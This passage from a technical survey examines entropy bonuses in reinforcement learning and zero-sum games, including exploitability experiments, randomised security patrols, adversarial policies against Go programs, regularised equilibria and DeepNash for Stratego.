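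In a follow-up experiment, Ashlag and colleagues tested whether the state-entropy agent depended on very random actions. They took an agent trained with both bonuses and trained it for two million more steps with only the state-entropy bonus. Its policy entropy fell significantly, but it did about as well with the obstacle as before. This suggests that covering many states mattered more than choosing each action randomly.

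An agent can have high state entropy and still be predictable. If it always follows the same long loop, it spreads its time evenly over many states, but an observer can predict every step. Ashlag and colleagues describe how training can produce this behaviour. An agent that estimates its state entropy from a single episode can raise the estimate by always taking the longest route to the goal. In the pushing task, estimates based on too few episodes could make state entropy less effective than policy entropy. Performance without the obstacle hardly changed, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

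State entropy also becomes harder to estimate as the number of dimensions grows. Halving the error in an estimate of policy entropy takes about four times as many episodes. For state entropy in ten dimensions, Ashlag and colleagues' error rate implies that it takes about 1,000 times as many. In the pushing task, they reduced this difficulty by measuring only the puck's position, which has two dimensions, but they had to choose in advance which part of the state mattered.

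Ashlag and colleagues also prove that no bonus of this kind can equal the worst-case reward over a set of changed environments if it depends only on the policy and the original transitions. Suppose every action in every state earns the same reward. Changing the transitions then doesn't affect what the agent earns, so the correct bonus is zero for every policy. An entropy bonus doesn't depend on the rewards, so it would also have to be zero in every other problem. Entropy can therefore give a lower bound on the worst case, but not its exact value.

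An entropy bonus can increase the damage from bad luck. Suppose one action always earns 10, while another earns −90 with probability 0.1 and 21 otherwise, for an average of 9.9. An ordinary agent takes the certain 10. At $\sigma = 1$, the soft-optimal agent chooses the risky action 47.5% of the time, and its average reward in the worst 5% of cases is about −85. An adversary who could make any outcome up to 20 times as likely could reduce the agent's expected reward to the same level. Ashlag and colleagues prove that, for any $\sigma$, a suitable environment can make this kind of loss arbitrarily large.

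## Opponents who study a fixed policy

The checkpoint study by Shen and How tests the exploitability argument more directly than experiments with walls and displaced pucks, because its adversaries respond to the agent's actions. The agents had finished training and had never faced these adversaries.

### The checkpoint experiment

A stranger starts 12 units from the checkpoint. In each of 10 rounds, the agent gives a hand signal, uses a loudspeaker or fires a flare, and the stranger then stays put or comes one unit closer. The agent uses Bayes' rule to update its belief that the stranger is hostile. Its reward in each round is the negative entropy of this belief, minus a penalty if it has disturbed a harmless stranger.

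To train the soft-Q agent, Shen and How simulated a range of hostile strangers. Each one compromises between a Boltzmann policy $\pi_{\text{goal}}$, which tries to get close quickly, and an imitation of a harmless stranger, $\pi_{\text{harmless}}$. It minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{goal}}) + \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{harmless}}),$$

which gives a policy proportional to $(\pi_{\text{goal}}\,\pi_{\text{harmless}}^{\beta})^{1/(1+\beta)}$. Here $\beta$ is the level of deception, and a second parameter sets how consistently the stranger pursues its goal. Both vary between 1 and 2 from one training episode to the next.

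The table shows what the agent can learn from the signals. The penalties and the harmless stranger's responses come from the study. The hostile stranger's responses are an example that assumes $\beta = 1$ and a stranger who would come closer 90% of the time if it weren't pretending. The last column gives the agent's belief after the stranger comes closer, if that belief started at 0.5.

| Signal | Penalty if harmless | Harmless stranger comes closer | Hostile stranger comes closer | Belief afterwards |
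|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 0.1 | 40% | 71% | 0.64 |
| Loudspeaker | 0.3 | 25% | 63% | 0.72 |
| Flare | 0.7 | 10% | 50% | 0.83 |

The comparison agent is a chance-constrained planner. It treats the stranger's response probabilities as slightly uncertain, finds the value that each action has a 95% probability of meeting or exceeding, and picks the action for which that value is highest. The resulting policy is deterministic. It uses the hand signal when the belief is below a threshold and the loudspeaker otherwise, and never fires the flare.

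Shen and How then tested both agents against two new kinds of adversary. For the first, they used soft Q-learning to train strangers to work against the agent, with varying weight on getting close to the checkpoint. These strangers could see the agent's belief as well as its latest signal. On average over 10 training runs, the soft-Q agent did slightly better than the planner at every weight.

The second adversary was a hand-written deceiver. After a hand signal or loudspeaker warning, it came closer if the agent's belief that it was hostile was at or below a chosen threshold, and stopped otherwise. It always came closer after a flare. Against this adversary, the soft-Q agent ended with a much higher average belief that the stranger was hostile.

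### Why the deceiver failed against the soft-Q agent

Shen and How attribute the large difference to the planner's deterministic structure, which lets the deceiver steer the belief. Steering does work against a planner that never fires a flare. With the example probabilities and a threshold of 0.2, once the belief is below the threshold, a deceiver facing only hand signals can keep it from rising above 0.31.

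However, the deceiver responds after seeing each signal rather than predicting the agent's actions, and it uses the same rule for the hand signal and the loudspeaker. The soft-Q agent differs in that it fires flares, and the deceiver's reaction to them reveals what it is. In the example, one flare raises the belief from 0.2 to 0.56, although the deceiver can lower it again by stopping in the next few rounds.

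A Boltzmann policy gives every action some probability, so the soft-Q agent occasionally fires a flare. Based on the penalties alone, it would do so in about 9% of rounds at $\sigma = 0.25$ and a belief of 0.2. A deterministic agent that fired a flare every few rounds could also expose this deceiver, and a deceiver that treated flares like the other signals would avoid this mistake however random the agent was. The advantage may therefore come from using an informative action that the deceiver ignores when planning.

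The small difference against the trained adversary is also hard to interpret. Shen and How think it probably arose because the soft-Q agent trained against varied opponents. The planner allowed for much less variety, since the standard deviation of its response probabilities was only about 0.03. In the example, after a hand signal, the hostile stranger has a 71% chance of coming closer at deception level 1 and a 61% chance at level 2, a difference of about three standard deviations.

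The trained adversary may also have been too weak to reveal much. Its reward is the negative of the agent's reward, plus a bonus for getting close. Since the agent is not penalized for disturbing a hostile stranger, the first term is the entropy of the agent's belief. Without the bonus for closeness, the adversary does best by keeping the belief at 0.5, and it gains nothing from convincing the agent that it is harmless. The agent gets as much reward for a confident mistake as for a confident correct belief, so the accumulated loss can miss the most dangerous failures. The adversary learned with an entropy bonus of its own, which would keep it from becoming an exact best response.

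Shen and How also found that the soft-Q agent's advantage was generally larger when the adversary departed further from the assumed one, as measured by KL divergence. They take this as evidence that the soft-Q agent copes better with a wrong model, and suggest that it may offer a better compromise than either standard planning or an equilibrium strategy. But they did not test an equilibrium strategy, and the correlation would look the same whether the advantage came from randomness, varied training or flares.

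Separating these causes would require training a deterministic version of the soft-Q agent on the same opponents, then training an adversary specifically against it. It would also help to train agents at several values of $\sigma$ and measure how much a new adversary gains against each. Shen and How report neither comparison, and they did not choose $\sigma = 0.25$ to make the agent hard to exploit.

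### Training against varied opponents

In a follow-up study, Shen and How tested the effect of varied opponents separately. In their game, an officer must decide whether a disguised figure crossing an eight-by-eight area is an enemy or an ally. Tagging an enemy earns a reward of 10, and tagging an ally brings a penalty of 20. The officer can also run a test that gives the right answer 80% of the time, but each use carries a larger penalty than the last. An enemy can run straight home, or first head for the ally's base to look harmless.

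The researchers trained one officer against four opponents that differed in how heavily they discounted future rewards, and each of the other officers against one opponent. They then froze every officer's policy and trained a new opponent to beat it. The officer with four opponents earned the least during training and the most in this test. An officer trained against a single opponent did significantly worse in the test than in training, even when that opponent had the same discount factor as the new one.

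A more elaborate version also created mutated opponents and used a search to choose which to keep. The search favoured sets that produced an officer who was hard for a newly trained opponent to beat, and it penalised large sets to save computation.

| Training opponents | Reward in training | Reward against a new opponent |
|---|---|---|
| One | −11.8 | −16.5 |
| Several, without the search | −15.0 | −15.6 |
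| Several, chosen by the search | −13.2 | −14.4 |

The officer trained against a single opponent lost 4.7 when it faced a new one, while the officer trained against the selected opponents lost 1.2. This supports Shen and How's explanation for the small advantage in the checkpoint study. The experiments varied the opponents but not the officer's entropy, so they do not show whether more randomness would also have helped.

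### Littman's soccer experiment

Freezing a policy and training a challenger against it goes back at least to Littman's 1994 soccer experiment. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that the work grew out of his wish to apply reinforcement learning to "sumo", a video game designed by his mentor David Ackley.

In the soccer game, each player moves one square in any of four directions or stands still. Both players choose at the same time, and the game carries out the two moves in random order. A player with the ball loses it by trying to enter the other's square, so a defender who correctly predicts the attacker's next square can stand there and take the ball. In some positions, a defender can block any deterministic attack forever, and only an attacker who randomises is sure of getting an opening.

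Minimax-Q stores a value for every pair of moves and uses linear programming to solve a small zero-sum game in each state. It randomises only where doing so raises the worst-case payoff. Littman trained each algorithm for a million steps, once against a random player and once against a copy of itself. The next table gives the results against a hand-written opponent and against the trained challengers. The last column, calculated from Littman's figures, is goals scored minus goals conceded in 100,000 steps against the challenger.

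| Policy | Training partner | Won against hand-written opponent | Won against challenger | Games with a goal, against challenger | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 48.1% | 35.0% | 4,300 | −1,290 |
| Minimax-Q | Copy of itself | 53.7% | 37.5% | 4,400 | −1,100 |
| Q-learning | Random player | 26.1% | 0% | 5,500 | −5,500 |
| Q-learning | Copy of itself | 76.3% | 0% | 1,200 | −1,200 |

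The last policy beat the hand-written opponent most often, but could not score against its challenger. Littman found that the policy had happened to learn a perfect defence against the hand-written opponent. A slightly different opponent could have reversed the results of the two Q-learning policies.

Judged by goal difference, only one of the two deterministic policies was much easier to exploit than the minimax-Q policies, although the win rates suggest that both were. Goal difference is closer to exploitability because a goal is worth one point, and the win rates leave out draws, which the experiment declared at random with a one-in-ten chance at every step. The Q-learning policy that trained against its copy never scored, but it conceded so rarely that its goal difference was about the same as those of the minimax-Q policies. The challenger may have learned badly against this policy.

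The random player, whose policy had the highest possible entropy, lost nearly every game.

### From random patrols to security games

Paruchuri and colleagues designed their random patrols for attackers about whom almost nothing is known. The researchers cannot calculate a best response without knowing the attackers' payoffs, so they maximise the patrol policy's entropy while keeping its reward above a minimum.

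They considered the exact problem too hard to solve reliably because they believed the entropy of a policy, weighted by how often the patrol visits each state, was neither convex nor concave in the visit frequencies. But the log-sum inequality shows that it is concave, so soft value iteration, combined with a search for the $\sigma$ that meets the reward requirement, can find the solution efficiently.

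Their simplest approximation mixes the best deterministic policy with a uniform one. If $x^*$ and $\bar x$ are the visit frequencies of the two policies, the mixture is

$$x = (1-b)\,x^* + b\,\bar x,$$

where $b$ is just large enough to use up the reward that the designer is willing to lose. The method is fast, but it adds dangerous actions as readily as harmless ones. Suppose three actions are worth 10, 9 and 0, and the designer requires an average of 9.

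| Method | Worth 10 | Worth 9 | Worth 0 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with the uniform policy | 0.818 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.60 |
| Boltzmann policy | 0.523 | 0.419 | 0.058 | 0.87 |

The Boltzmann policy gets more entropy for the same reward by randomising mainly between the two good actions. Paruchuri and colleagues tested a second approximation, which sets a minimum probability for each action in each state. The exact method reached only about 10% more entropy on average than this approximation and took seven times as long.

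Two later projects by the same researchers gave the attacker specific goals. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues (2007) study the approach behind the Los Angeles airport schedules, in which attackers learn the defender's probabilities before they act. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) extends this approach to air marshals on international flights.

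In Jain and colleagues' model, the payoffs depend only on which target the attacker chooses and whether a patrol covers it. At their example target, the defender gains 5 and the attacker loses 10 if a patrol covers the attack; otherwise the defender loses 20 and the attacker gains 30. Suppose the defender has only one patrol for this target and a lesser one, where the payoffs are the same if the attack is covered, but the defender loses only 5 and the attacker gains only 10 if it is not.

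| Patrol at the main target | Attacker's choice | Defender's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Main target | −7.50 |
| 75%, in proportion to the attacker's possible gain | Lesser target | −2.50 |
| Just over 66.7% | Lesser target | −1.67 |

When the defender covers the main target exactly two-thirds of the time, the attacker expects 3.33 from either target. Slightly more coverage of the main target makes the attacker choose the lesser one, which the defender prefers. The defender therefore has to work out how the attacker will respond, as well as give more coverage to valuable targets. The best mixture in this example has less entropy than an even split.

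The assumption that attackers always choose their best target is a strong one. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012), in *PROTECT*, relax it for boat patrols by the United States Coast Guard. Their attacker chooses target $i$ with probability

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(\lambda G_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\lambda G_j)},$$

where $G_i$ is the attacker's expected payoff from that target. This is a Boltzmann policy with $\sigma = 1/\lambda$, but here the softness describes an attacker who makes mistakes, and the defender calculates an exact best mixture against it. Based partly on advice from Coast Guard experts, An and colleagues considered values of $\lambda$ between 0.5 and 4 plausible and settled on 1.5.

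| Method | What the attacker knows | What the attacker wants | How the attacker chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy maximisation (Paruchuri and colleagues) | The policy and the patrol's state | Unknown | Exploits any predictability |
| Airport and flight schedules (Jain and colleagues) | The probabilities | Estimated payoffs for each type of attacker | Always takes the best target |
| Coast Guard patrols (An and colleagues) | The probabilities | The opposite of what the defender wants | Usually takes a good target |

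In the hiding game, if the opponent makes mistakes with $\lambda = 1.5$, the best probability of searching L rises from 0.2 to about 0.285. The agent then earns 0.86 on average, compared with 0.80 for the minimax strategy and 0.64 for the uniform policy. If the opponent makes no mistakes, the same strategy earns only 0.715. Allowing for mistakes moves the best strategy slightly towards the uniform policy here, but it stays much closer to the minimax strategy.

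An and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of the port of Boston. Uniform patrols did well against an attacker who chose targets at random, but did rapidly worse as the attacker became more rational. The mixture for $\lambda = 1.5$ did better than the mixture for a perfectly rational attacker over the range they considered plausible. Its advantage grew when they added errors in how crews carried out the patrols.

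The Boston software also uses maximum entropy, but only for choices that don't affect the payoffs. Many patrol routes cover the same areas with the same activities in a different order. The software first calculates the best probability for each set of areas and activities, then chooses uniformly among the routes for that set. This makes surveillance harder without moving protection away from the targets that need it.

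### What the deployments showed

The airport police had used the software for more than two years by the time of Jain and colleagues' report. By January 2009, officers had inspected 285,589 vehicles at checkpoints it scheduled. They detected 30 drug-related offences in 2008, compared with 4 in the 15 months before they began using the software. The total number of offences detected, including firearms violations, was also higher.

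Jain and colleagues warn against reading too much into these numbers, partly because the number of checkpoints changed. Many of the people caught may also never have studied the schedule, in which case their arrests are weak evidence about the effect of unpredictability. The researchers did not attempt a controlled trial, which would have meant alternating between the old and new schedules for six months to a year with everything else unchanged. They noted that attackers would respond differently to a strategy that kept changing while they were observing it.

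They relied on simulations instead, in which calculated schedules again did better than uniform ones. For air marshals in the largest region, with 2,571 flights, uniform scheduling achieved 81% of the calculated schedule's payoff. In another simulation, attackers spent up to 100 days watching the checkpoints for patterns. The calculated schedule did better than both a regular cycle and random schedules that, like the police's earlier ones, never used the same checkpoint two days running.

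The Boston patrols began using the software in April 2011. Earlier records show a clear weekly pattern, with many patrols on one day and few on another, and no consistent priority for the more valuable targets. Under the new schedules, the quiet day disappeared and crews visited valuable targets consistently. A team of mock attackers, set up by the Coast Guard to assess the port as a terrorist would, judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported more illicit activity, without any increase in boats or staff. But they had received better guidance on patrolling at the same time, so the new schedule may not have been the reason for the increase.

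Route Fifty's *Advanced game theory goes to work for homeland security* (2016) reports that all these systems were still in use, and that the Coast Guard was running its version in Boston, New York, Los Angeles and Houston. Their continued use shows that security services found the schedules practical and worth keeping. It is weaker evidence that attackers found them harder to exploit, and the schedules used calculated mixtures rather than an entropy bonus.

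### Adversaries trained against game-playing agents

Controlled tests are easier with game-playing agents, because researchers can freeze the agent and train an attacker against it for as long as they like. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) did this with simulated robots trained by playing against other learning agents. In one contest, the victim has to run past an opponent. An ordinary opponent stopped it in 47% of episodes, while an attacker trained against the frozen victim stopped it in 86%, without ever standing up. The attacker's posture disrupted the victim's behaviour, and victims that could not see the attacker's position resisted it much better.

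Gleave and colleagues define the victim as a fixed stochastic policy, so the attacker can learn a best response to its action probabilities. Randomness in the victim's movements helps little if the attacker can put the victim in a situation where most of its likely actions are bad. The paper mainly compares victims that can see the attacker with victims that cannot, so it does not show whether a deterministic victim would have done worse.

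Such an attacker is usually trained on the outcome of the game. Fujimoto, Doster and colleagues (2021) suggest that an attacker that sees only the victim's actions, and doesn't know the victim's reward, can instead try to maximise the entropy of the victim's policy. High entropy means that the victim no longer strongly prefers any action, which may be because the attacker has driven it into unfamiliar or hopeless situations. For a soft-Q agent, high entropy is ambiguous, because its policy is also random when several actions are equally good. Its entropy bonus also rewards it for reaching states where it can act randomly, so the attacker and the agent could end up pursuing the same states.

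The best-known attacks are on programs that play Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes attackers trained against KataGo, one of the strongest programs. They won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings, although they did not play Go well by ordinary standards. The most effective attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it wrongly treats as safe until the attacker captures it.

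In Go, unlike in soccer or the hiding game, a perfect player would not need to be unpredictable, because players take turns and see the whole board. The attack exploits a mistake in how the program judges certain positions. Human experts learned to use it without a computer's help, and it also worked against other Go programs without further training, so it cannot depend on predicting one program's exact moves. If the program chose at random among moves that all fail to address the same danger, it would still have the weakness. Choosing from a wider range would make it play more bad moves in every game.

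Attempts to repair the programs have focused on the mistake itself. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of the attack, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with variations on the same ring-shaped trap.

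## Entropy regularisation when both players adapt

The soccer policies and Go programs had stopped learning before their challengers began to train. An opponent that learns alongside the agent changes the action values the agent uses to compute its Boltzmann policy. The same entropy bonus then leads to a different policy, which is much safer in the hiding game.

### The regularised equilibrium

Suppose that both players in a zero-sum game receive an entropy bonus with weight $\sigma$. In a regularised equilibrium, each player's policy is the Boltzmann response to the other's:

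$$\pi_\sigma(a) \propto \exp\big(u(a,o_\sigma)/\sigma\big), \qquad o_\sigma(b) \propto \exp\big(-u(\pi_\sigma,b)/\sigma\big).$$

Economists call this a logit quantal response equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey proposed it in 1995 for players who know their payoffs only imperfectly, as Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, explain. The same pair of policies solves

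$$\max_\pi\min_o\;\big[u(\pi,o)+\sigma H(\pi)-\sigma H(o)\big],$$

and for any positive $\sigma$ there is exactly one such pair.

In the hiding game, let $p$ be the probability that the agent searches L and $q$ the probability that the opponent hides there. Searching L earns $4q$ on average and searching R earns $1-q$. Hiding in L costs the opponent $4p$ and hiding in R costs it $1-p$. The two Boltzmann responses are therefore

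$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(5q-1)/\sigma}}, \qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{(5p-1)/\sigma}}.$$

The table gives the numerical solutions. Its last column repeats the earlier calculation for an agent that trains against a fixed opponent who hides evenly.

| σ | Agent searches L | Opponent hides in L | Agent's entropy (nats) | Guaranteed payoff | Guaranteed payoff, fixed opponent in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
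| 4 | 0.559 | 0.390 | 0.686 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.191 | 0.693 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.285 | 0.154 | 0.598 | 0.715 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.231 | 0.176 | 0.540 | 0.769 | below 0.0001 |
| Limit at 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.8 | 0 |

At $\sigma = 0.25$, the agent trained against an adapting opponent guarantees 0.715, while the agent trained against a fixed opponent guarantees 0.0025. Both agents use the same formula and entropy bonus, so the protection comes from the opponent's adaptation during training, which changes the action values. Against the fixed opponent, searching L is worth 2 and searching R is worth 0.5. The adapting opponent has learned to avoid L, so the values are 0.62 and 0.85, and the agent mostly searches R.

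More entropy doesn't make the equilibrium policy safer either. As $\sigma$ falls from 1 to 0, the agent becomes less random and its guarantee rises. Above $\sigma = 1.08$, the policy guarantees less than the 0.5 an agent could get by tossing a coin.

The remaining error comes from the opponent's entropy bonus. If only the agent received a bonus, it would search L with probability exactly 0.2 at any $\sigma$ up to about 0.72. At $\sigma = 0.25$, the opponent would hide in L with probability 0.131, the figure a designer with a fixed model would have had to guess. However, training against an opponent without a bonus requires finding exact best responses, which takes a lot of computation in a large game.

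### A bound on exploitability

The entropy bonus limits how much either player can gain by leaving the regularised equilibrium. The earlier limit on the reward that a soft-optimal agent gives up applies directly to the agent's policy against $o_\sigma$:

$$\max_\pi u(\pi,o_\sigma) - u(\pi_\sigma,o_\sigma) \;\le\; \sigma H(\pi_\sigma).$$

Likewise, the opponent can reduce the agent's payoff by at most $\sigma H(o_\sigma)$ by switching to a best response. The value of the game $v^*$ cannot exceed what the agent's best response earns against $o_\sigma$. Adding the two inequalities therefore gives, for $n$ agent actions and $m$ opponent actions,

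$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\sigma) \;\le\; \sigma\big(H(\pi_\sigma)+H(o_\sigma)\big) \;\le\; \sigma(\ln n+\ln m).$$

In the hiding game at $\sigma = 0.25$, the last bound is 0.35, while the true exploitability is 0.085. To guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.01, a designer would need to lower $\sigma$ to 0.0072. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of actions, but in a discounted game with many steps it also grows roughly in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

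No such bound holds for an agent trained against a fixed opponent, whose guarantee in the table falls towards zero as $\sigma$ does.

### Why learning cycles without an entropy term

An equilibrium is useful only if the players can reach it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who notices that its opponent favours rock will play paper more often. The opponent then shifts towards scissors, the first player towards rock, and so on. Neither player settles on the uniform policy, although it is the only one that no opponent can exploit.

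The replicator dynamics, a standard model of gradual learning, describe this process in continuous time. Each action's probability grows in proportion to how far its value exceeds the average:

$$\frac{d\pi(a)}{dt} = \pi(a)\Big[Q(a)-\sum_{a'}\pi(a')Q(a')\Big].$$

Let $D$ be the sum of the two players' KL divergences from the equilibrium, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|\pi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(o^*\|o)$. Differentiating gives

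$$\frac{dD}{dt} = u(\pi,o^*)-u(\pi^*,o).$$

In rock-paper-scissors, both terms on the right are zero because every policy earns 0 against a uniform opponent. $D$ therefore stays constant, and the players circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance. Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove that the dynamics of evolutionary zero-sum games such as this one return close to almost every starting point infinitely often if and only if some equilibrium uses every action.

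*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that a broad class of regularised learners cycles in zero-sum games, even if each player uses a different regulariser. These learners' regularisers smooth each player's response to its accumulated payoffs, but they don't add a bonus for randomness to the payoffs.

Adding the entropy bonus to the payoff replaces $Q(a)$ with $Q(a)-\sigma\ln\pi(a)$, which makes rare actions more attractive and common ones less so. If $D$ now measures the divergence from the regularised equilibrium, the payoff terms still cancel because the game is zero-sum, and what remains is

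$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\sigma\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\sigma\|\pi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_\sigma)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(o_\sigma\|o)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(o\|o_\sigma)\big] \;\le\; -\sigma D.$$

The distance therefore shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\sigma t}$, and the players spiral inwards.

Real algorithms take separate steps, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that a policy plays rock-paper-scissors against a copy of itself and multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q(a)}$ at every update, with $\eta = 0.1$. Near the uniform policy, it completes a cycle about every 109 updates, and its distance from uniform doubles every 420 or so. With an entropy term of $\sigma = 0.1$, the update becomes

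$$\pi_{t+1}(a) \propto \big[\pi_t(a)\,e^{\eta Q(a)}\big]^{1/(1+\eta\sigma)},$$

and the distance halves about every 84 updates instead. In this game the entropy term leaves the equilibrium where it was, since the uniform policy is both the minimax strategy and the regularised equilibrium.

Without an entropy term, self-play can fail to find the right random policy even though the players are free to randomise. This is a better reason for using entropy in games than unpredictability alone.

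### Removing the remaining error

In less symmetrical games, the designer has to remove the bias that the entropy term introduces. One way is to lower $\sigma$, but this slows learning. In a single-move game, the method of Cen and colleagues reaches the regularised equilibrium to a given accuracy in a number of updates roughly proportional to $1/\sigma$, so halving $\sigma$ roughly doubles the updates while halving the bound on exploitability. If $\sigma$ is chosen to suit the target, the method reaches an exploitability of $\varepsilon$ in about $1/\varepsilon$ updates, ignoring logarithmic factors and the size of the payoffs.

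The designer can also keep $\sigma$ fixed and change the reference policies. A uniform reference policy pulls both players towards uniform play. Once the players reach the regularised equilibrium, the designer uses their equilibrium strategies as the new reference policies and solves the game again. The penalty then pulls the players towards strategies that are usually closer to minimax than the previous reference policies were. If the reference policies are already minimax strategies, the penalty no longer pulls the players away from them.

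In the hiding game at $\sigma = 0.25$, the first solution guarantees 0.715, and the next four guarantee 0.770, 0.767, 0.797 and 0.799. An agent can thus approach the minimax guarantee of 0.8 without lowering $\sigma$, although the slight drop in the third round shows that a new reference policy does not always help immediately.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) bounds the error in terms of the reference policies. If the sum of what both players could gain against the reference pair is $\varepsilon$, the corresponding sum for the new solution is at most

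$$\varepsilon + \|R\|_\infty\sqrt{4\varepsilon/\sigma},$$

where $\|R\|_\infty$ is the largest payoff. The bound goes to zero as the reference pair becomes unexploitable, at any fixed $\sigma$. But it is always larger than $\varepsilon$, so it doesn't guarantee that a round of training improves on the reference pair. With a largest payoff of 4, $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, it allows 0.16.

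### Two-player soft Q-learning

The most direct extension of soft Q-learning to games comes from Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*. They wanted to make video-game opponents easier to beat. A perfect adversary bores human players, so they used the KL penalty as a dial for the opponent's strength. With equal weights and uniform reference policies $\rho$, the algorithm works as follows:

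1. Store a value $Q(s,a,b)$ for every state and every pair of actions.
2. For each of the agent's actions, combine the values over the opponent's actions $b$ with a soft minimum, $Q(s,a) = -\sigma\ln\sum_b\rho(b)\exp(-Q(s,a,b)/\sigma)$.
3. Choose the agent's action with the Boltzmann policy for these combined values, and the opponent's action with the mirror image of the same calculation.
4. Compute the soft value of the next state with a log-sum-exp over the agent's combined values.
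5. Move $Q(s,a,b)$ towards the reward plus the discounted soft value.

Grau-Moya and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction, so it has a single fixed point. They also let the two players have different weights, and changing the sign of the opponent's weight turns it from an adversary into a helper. On a five-by-six grid where the agent had to pick up an object and the opponent could block its way, the agent earned less as the opponent became more adversarial. In the video game Pong, the agent lost to a strongly adversarial opponent but beat weak or helpful ones. The method can also estimate an unknown opponent's strength from its moves and adjust the agent to match.

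These experiments show that the tuning works, but they do not measure exploitability, and the formulas do not give the regularised equilibrium. Step 2 calculates a separate soft minimum for each of the agent's actions, as if the opponent could see the action before replying. In the hiding game at $\sigma = 0.25$, this gives searching L and searching R combined values of 0.173 and 0.169. The agent therefore searches L with probability 0.505, which guarantees it 0.495, compared with 0.715 at the regularised equilibrium. Lowering $\sigma$ doesn't help, because an opponent who sees the action first can reduce the payoff from either search to zero.

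The paper's theorem that the game has a unique value is correct when the players choose simultaneously. But the published formulas give the hiding game a soft value of 0.17 when calculated from the agent's side and 1.00 when calculated from the opponent's.

Guan, Zhang and Tsiotras (2020), in *Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games via Entropy-Regularized Policy Approximation*, point out that this algorithm does not generally reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, both policies in such a pair are minimax strategies. They attribute the failure to the fixed regularisation. Their own method keeps a second table of ordinary action values, from which it periodically computes minimax policies by linear programming, as Littman's minimax-Q does at every update. These become the new reference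 policies, and the method then increases $\sigma$ so that the soft policies, which take less computation, stay close to them until the next linear-programming step.

This is the opposite of annealing. A large $\sigma$ is harmless when the reference policy is good, because it keeps the agent close to that policy instead of a uniform one. Guan and colleagues prove convergence to a Nash equilibrium under regularity conditions and report that their method is much faster than existing algorithms. But the protection against exploitation comes from the minimax calculation, and the entropy term only reduces how often that calculation is run.

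### Regularised Nash dynamics

Moving the reference policy is the central idea of regularised Nash dynamics. The method builds on *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (2020), which extended the cycling result to sequential games with hidden information. The paper also showed that changing the reward can make learning converge, though to a slightly different equilibrium. It then showed how to recover the original equilibrium when that equilibrium gives every action some probability.

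Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Stratego by playing against itself. Each player in Stratego secretly arranges 40 pieces and sees the type of an opposing piece only when the two meet. The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Change the rewards. Each player pays a penalty of $\sigma\ln(\pi(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a))$ for its action and receives the opponent's corresponding penalty, so the game remains zero-sum.
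2. Let both players learn until their policies settle. In simple games the replicator dynamics do this, and $D$ falls throughout.
3. Make the resulting policies the new reference policies.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate the steps with matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The minimax strategy is to choose heads half the time. If both reference policies start by choosing heads 99.9% of the time and $\sigma = 0.2$, then after the first round one player chooses heads 89.6% of the time and the other 26.3%. Solving the equations for two more rounds brings both probabilities within three percentage points of 50%.

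For Stratego, DeepNash uses a neural network in place of the exact policies and ends each round after a fixed number of learning steps. Its softmax output gives every move some probability, including blunders. To reduce this randomness, DeepNash learned to drop very unlikely moves in the last part of training, and extra rules filtered out the remaining mistakes during play.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website and reached third place in the site's rankings. It also won more than 97% of games against earlier Stratego programs. Perolat and colleagues describe it as robust against opponents who try to exploit it, but they could not measure its exploitability because finding a best response in Stratego is intractable. The human games took place over two weeks, so players had little chance to study the program, and a dedicated challenger might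 still find a weakness, as happened with KataGo.

In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months. The agent learned from wins and losses through ordinary policy-gradient self-play. Straka and colleagues single out two improvements, averaging the network's parameters over time, which made the deployed policy stronger, and using only the most informative samples, which made training more efficient. These results don't isolate the effect of randomness or show how the agent would do against a challenger trained to beat it.

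### Magnetic mirror descent

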